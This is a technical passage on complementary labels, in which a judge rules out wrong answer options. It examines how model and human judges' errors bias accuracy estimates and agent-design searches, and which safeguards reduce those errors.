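Most elimination experiments instead let the model choose which option to reject. This can produce fewer wrong labels. For the calibrated model from the earlier example, 5% of rejections are wrong when the model picks the option and 10% when a program assigns it. But letting the model choose can distort the accuracy estimate even if every label is correct, as with the judge that always rejected an absurd option.

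A judge could also list all the wrong options, which gives up to K−1 labels in one reply. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) presents a training method that accepts any number of labels per item, from none to K−1. Incomplete lists are a problem for estimating accuracy, because picking a random option from such a list favours the obviously wrong ones, just as letting the judge choose a single option freely does.

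A researcher can reduce this problem by drawing the option first and then checking whether it is on the list. Listing the correct option is then a false rejection, and leaving off a distractor is a false acceptance. In Ahn and Yin's example, the answer was C and GPT-4 listed C, D and E, so it made one false rejection (C) and two false acceptances (A and B).

### How many of the labels are wrong

Yin and colleagues assume that every reply is correct. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, extends their procedure to a judge that makes mistakes.

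The program draws the correct option with probability 1/K, and the judge then says "no" with probability β. It draws a wrong option with probability (K−1)/K, and the judge says "no" with probability 1−α. The share of "no" labels that rule out the correct option is therefore

ε = β / (β + (K − 1)(1 − α)).

Suppose a judge has a β of 0.15 and an α of 0.10, and labels 4,000 four-option questions:

| Option drawn | Questions | Judge says "no" | Judge says "yes" |
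|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 |

About 5% of the "no" labels are wrong (150 of 2,850), compared with 26% of the "yes" labels (300 of 1,150). The "no" labels are more accurate largely because most options are incorrect. A judge that labelled every option "no" would be wrong only 25% of the time, even though its labels would contain no information about the answers.

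Yin and colleagues keep the "yes" replies as ordinary labels, which would be risky with this judge. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those of the tested system, a system with 80% accuracy would be estimated, on average, at 68% from the "no" labels and 61% from the "yes" labels.

More options reduce the label error rate but don't improve the estimate. With ten options and the same α and β, only 1.8% of the "no" labels are wrong, yet the expected estimate is 67%. The formula multiplies each apparent error by nine instead of three, which cancels the improvement in the labels.

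The same cancellation makes it unclear why anyone would ask a model judge for complementary labels, since ordinary labels can give the same expected score. Suppose a judge picks one answer per question, is right 85% of the time, and bases its reply about any assigned option on that answer. With four options, its β is 0.15, its α is 0.05, and 5% of its "no" labels are wrong. The expected estimate for the system with 80% accuracy is then 69%. If the judge gave its answers as ordinary labels instead, 15% of them would be wrong, but the system's expected score would still be 69%.

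The two figures agree for any number of options, provided the judge's wrong answers are spread evenly across the distractors and are unrelated to the system's. Since complementary labels are also less precise, a judge that can answer the whole question should do so. Rejections are useful when it is easier to judge one option than to find the answer. This is true for Yin and colleagues' specialists, and for the engineers in another of their examples, who can confirm that a bug doesn't come from their component without knowing where it does come from. A model with access to only one component's records might be able to do the same, though Yin and colleagues don't test this.

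False acceptances also make some wrong options less likely to be ruled out than others. Suppose the judge always rejects two of the three distractors but accepts the third, a tempting one, 30% of the time. Its average α is still 0.10, but the tempting option gets 26% of the correct rejections instead of 33%. If a system with 80% accuracy picks that option whenever it is wrong, its expected estimate is 84%, even with a β of zero. If the judge accepted the tempting option every time, the "no" labels would miss all of the system's errors. This bias is most likely when the judge and the system are built on the same model, since both would probably err on the same options.

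### How often people reject the right answer

The best evidence on human errors, with which those of model judges can be compared, comes from *CLImage*. Wang and colleagues recruited crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them three cents for every ten images. Three workers labelled each image, each with a new draw of four class names.

Their label error rates of 2.8% to 5.2% make the workers look more reliable than they were. The correct class was often missing from the four names, and then no choice could be wrong. With ten classes, a random draw of four includes the correct one 40% of the time, and with 20 classes 20% of the time. Dividing the error rates by these shares shows how often workers rejected the correct class when they could have:

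| Dataset | Classes | Wrong labels | Correct class rejected when on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLCIFAR10 | 10 | 3.9% | 10% |
| CLCIFAR20 | 20 | 2.8% | 14% |
| CLMicroImageNet10 | 10 | 5.2% | 13% |
| CLMicroImageNet20 | 20 | 3.2% | 16% |

Choosing at random would give 25%. The totals fit more than one explanation. The observed rate on CLCIFAR10 would result if workers clicked at random on 39% of the images, or if they overlooked the word "incorrect" on 10% of the images and named the class they saw, as the small language models seemed to do.

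Wang and colleagues also compare these workers with others who gave ordinary labels to the same kinds of image. On CIFAR-10, people made 80% fewer errors than random guessing when they named the correct class, but only 61% fewer when they named an incorrect one. With 20 classes, the reductions were 73% and 44%. People may therefore share some of the models' weakness at elimination, although the two groups worked under different conditions.

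The workers preferred to reject things that are easy to recognise. On one dataset they often rejected "pizza" and "torch" and seldom "cardigan" or "alp". Drawing a single option at random and asking a yes/no question about it would remove this bias. Wang and colleagues suggest such questions as future work, so their error rates are not measurements of β.

Extra labels made up for some of the errors. When Wang and colleagues used all three workers' labels for each CLCIFAR10 image instead of one, the accuracy of one training method rose from 38.9% to 49.8%. Training on ordinary labels gave an accuracy of 82.8%.

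Wang and colleagues also tried simulated label errors, which were a poor substitute for real ones. A loss function designed for noisy labels reached 41.3% accuracy with simulated errors, 23 points more than with the workers' labels. Part of this gap may be because they give the simulated error rate for each class as 3.93% divided by ten, which would mean far fewer errors than the workers made. A training method for a judge's complementary labels would likewise need testing on the judge's own rejections, because real mistakes tend to fall on particular classes and images.

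### Models that have supplied complementary labels

Few studies have used models to supply complementary labels, and the known examples involve images. Mai and colleagues show a vision-language model an image with four class names in shuffled order and ask, "Which label does not belong to this image?" They build on ACLImage, an earlier collection also labelled by a vision-language model. *CAVA* (2026), a paper about judging the value of complementary-label data, cites another on the "unexplored potential" of vision-language models for producing these labels.

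Mai and colleagues' prompt lets the model choose which class to reject, so it could cause the kind of error seen in the elimination experiments. In their practical version, similar-looking images share four randomly drawn class names, which can include the true class, so the model can wrongly reject it. They also tested a version in which the four names never included the true class, which rules out this error. Two training methods reached about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with those labels, but that version requires knowing every image's true class in advance.

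In *Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models as Noisy Partial Annotators*, Wang, Xie and colleagues study a related task in which a model that matches images with text, such as CLIP, proposes a set of candidate classes. Every class outside the set is in effect a complementary label, so if the set omits the true class, the model has wrongly eliminated it.

None of these studies tests a language model on judging an assigned option in a text question, and its α and β on that task have not yet been measured.

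### Training agents on rejections

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to improve agents, which are systems that take a language model through several steps before it answers. They worked with ADAS and AFlow, two programs that search for better agents. Each program proposes a design, scores it on validation questions, and uses the scores to guide its next proposals. Yin and colleagues replaced the usual score, accuracy on gold answers, with either *q*, the share of questions on which the agent avoids the option ruled out by the complementary label, or the accuracy estimate calculated from *q*.

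The table gives the percentage accuracy of the selected agents on separate test questions:

| Benchmark | ADAS, using *q* | ADAS, using the estimate | AFlow, using *q* | AFlow, using the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| MATH | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

Yin and colleagues report that both programs beat seven hand-designed methods on all three benchmarks, counting the better score in each case. On Medical Abstracts, the best ADAS agent extracts a numbered list of medical principles from the text, then uses the list to classify the text. The best AFlow agent writes a review, drafts several answers and combines them.

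The gains are encouraging but hard to attribute to the labels. The comparison is with hand-designed methods, so it doesn't show how well a search using gold answers would have done. Choosing the better of two results also makes the method look stronger than it would if the search were run only once.

Both scores put any set of agents in the same order, because the estimate multiplies real differences between agents by K−1, the same factor by which it multiplies random error in *q*. The 6.2-point gap for ADAS on Medical Abstracts must therefore come from chance differences between searches, or from the program reacting to the size of the scores as well as their order. Yin and colleagues instead attribute the differences between the two scores to the estimate's extra variance.

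Chance could easily have a large effect on the results of the GPQA search, which had 88 validation questions. With one complementary label per question, the accuracy estimate for an agent that answers 47% of questions correctly would have a standard error of 12 percentage points.

Yin and colleagues generated these labels from the gold answers, so no label ruled out a correct answer. With a judge's labels, the search could reward an agent for avoiding correct answers. Suppose the judge has ruled out the correct option on 50 of 1,000 four-option questions. An agent that is 80% accurate throughout picks the ruled-out option on 40 of those 50 questions and on about 63 of the others, so its estimated accuracy is 69%. A second agent gives the same answers except on the 50 mislabelled questions, where it is always wrong. Its true accuracy is 76%, but its estimated accuracy is 81%, so the search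 would prefer it.

An agent is rewarded more for abandoning a correct answer on a mislabelled question than for correcting a mistake on a properly labelled one. Suppose each question has four options, and each answer that matches the ruled-out option counts as three errors. A wrong answer on a properly labelled question has a one-in-three chance of matching, so correcting it lowers the estimated number of errors by one on average. A correct answer on a mislabelled question always matches, so abandoning it lowers the estimate by three. With K options, the second reward is K−1 times the first.

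An agent can earn this reward only if the mislabelled questions have something in common. If the judge rejects correct options at random, no agent can be designed to avoid them, and the errors mainly bring the scores of good and bad agents closer together. But if the judge tends to reject short correct options, as the vision-language models did, an agent that avoids short options will score better. An agent built on the same model as the judge may not need to search for such a pattern, because it may already make the same mistakes.

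### Safeguards and their costs

One precaution is to ask the judge both "Is C correct?" and "Is C incorrect?", and to keep a rejection only if both replies support it. How much this helps depends on how often both replies are wrong about the same option. Suppose the judge rejects 15% of correct options and 90% of wrong ones with the first prompt, as before, and 20% and 80% with the second. If the errors are independent, the judge rejects 3% of correct options and 72% of wrong ones under both prompts, and the label error rate falls from 5.3% to 1.4%. If the errors overlap as much as possible, it rejects 15% of correct options and 80% of wrong ones under both prompts. The label error rate then rises slightly to 5.9%, because the filter has removed only good labels.

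The two-option experiments suggest that real models fall between these extremes. GPT-3.5 with chain of thought failed at both direct answering and elimination on 3.5% of CommonsenseQA questions, nearly four times the 0.9% expected if the two kinds of error were independent.

Repeating a single prompt and taking the majority reply would be easier to set up but would catch fewer errors. Ahn and Yin found that some models, including Llama 3 and Falcon, answered the same prompt fairly consistently but still contradicted themselves when the prompt was reversed.

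Filtering also changes the mix of questions. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and a system answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If the judge's replies agree on 90% of the easy questions but only 40% of the hard ones, the expected estimate from the remaining labels is 78%, even if all those labels are correct. Yin and colleagues warn that their combined estimate requires the ordinary and complementary labels to come from the same mix of questions, a condition that a filter can break without anyone noticing.

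Letting the judge abstain causes a similar problem. A judge that can answer "unsure" instead of guessing should reject fewer correct options, but it will probably abstain most often on plausible distractors. Its remaining rejections are then of options that the tested system rarely picks, which raises the accuracy estimate. Abstention does less harm in training, where a method such as the one in *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* can still use unlabelled items. For an accuracy estimate, a person should rule on the options that the judge leaves undecided, so that every drawn option gets a verdict.

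Using several judges works best if they make different mistakes. If two judges each have a β of 0.15 and an α of 0.10 and their errors are unrelated, keeping only joint rejections reduces the label error rate to 0.9%. Judges trained on similar data will share more errors than this, and keeping only the labels they agree on again favours easy questions. The mistakes of Yin and colleagues' specialists should vary somewhat because each specialist judges only one option, but if a single model plays every specialist, they all share its weaknesses.

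The remaining safeguard is to measure ε on questions with gold answers and correct the estimate for it, but for a single system, scoring it directly on those questions is more precise. Estimating an ε of 0.05 to within 0.02 with 95% confidence requires checking about 456 rejections (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02²). With four options and a system that is 80% accurate, the corrected accuracy then has an uncertainty of 5.5 points, compared with 3.7 points for direct scoring on the same 456 gold answers.

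The researcher can measure ε with fewer gold questions by asking the judge about every option of each question and putting the resulting α and β into the formula. Checking rejections of randomly drawn options takes more questions because the drawn option is correct on only a quarter of four-option questions, so most checked rejections provide little information about β. For the judge with a β of 0.15 and an α of 0.10, about 136 gold questions would be enough to estimate ε to within 0.02.

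The correction is more worthwhile when a researcher compares many systems on a large set of judged questions, because an error in ε moves all of their scores in the same direction and mostly cancels out of the differences. Suppose two systems have accuracies of 80% and 70%, and ε is 0.05. With 10,000 complementary labels and 456 checked rejections, the corrected difference between them has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with about 2.8 points when both systems are scored on the 456 gold answers alone. This advantage depends on the judge's mistakes being unrelated to those of either system.

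The measured ε must also apply to questions without gold answers. These are often harder, and Yin and colleagues designed their method for questions that no single expert can answer. A judge is likely to reject correct options more often on such questions than on those people have already solved, which would make the correction too small.
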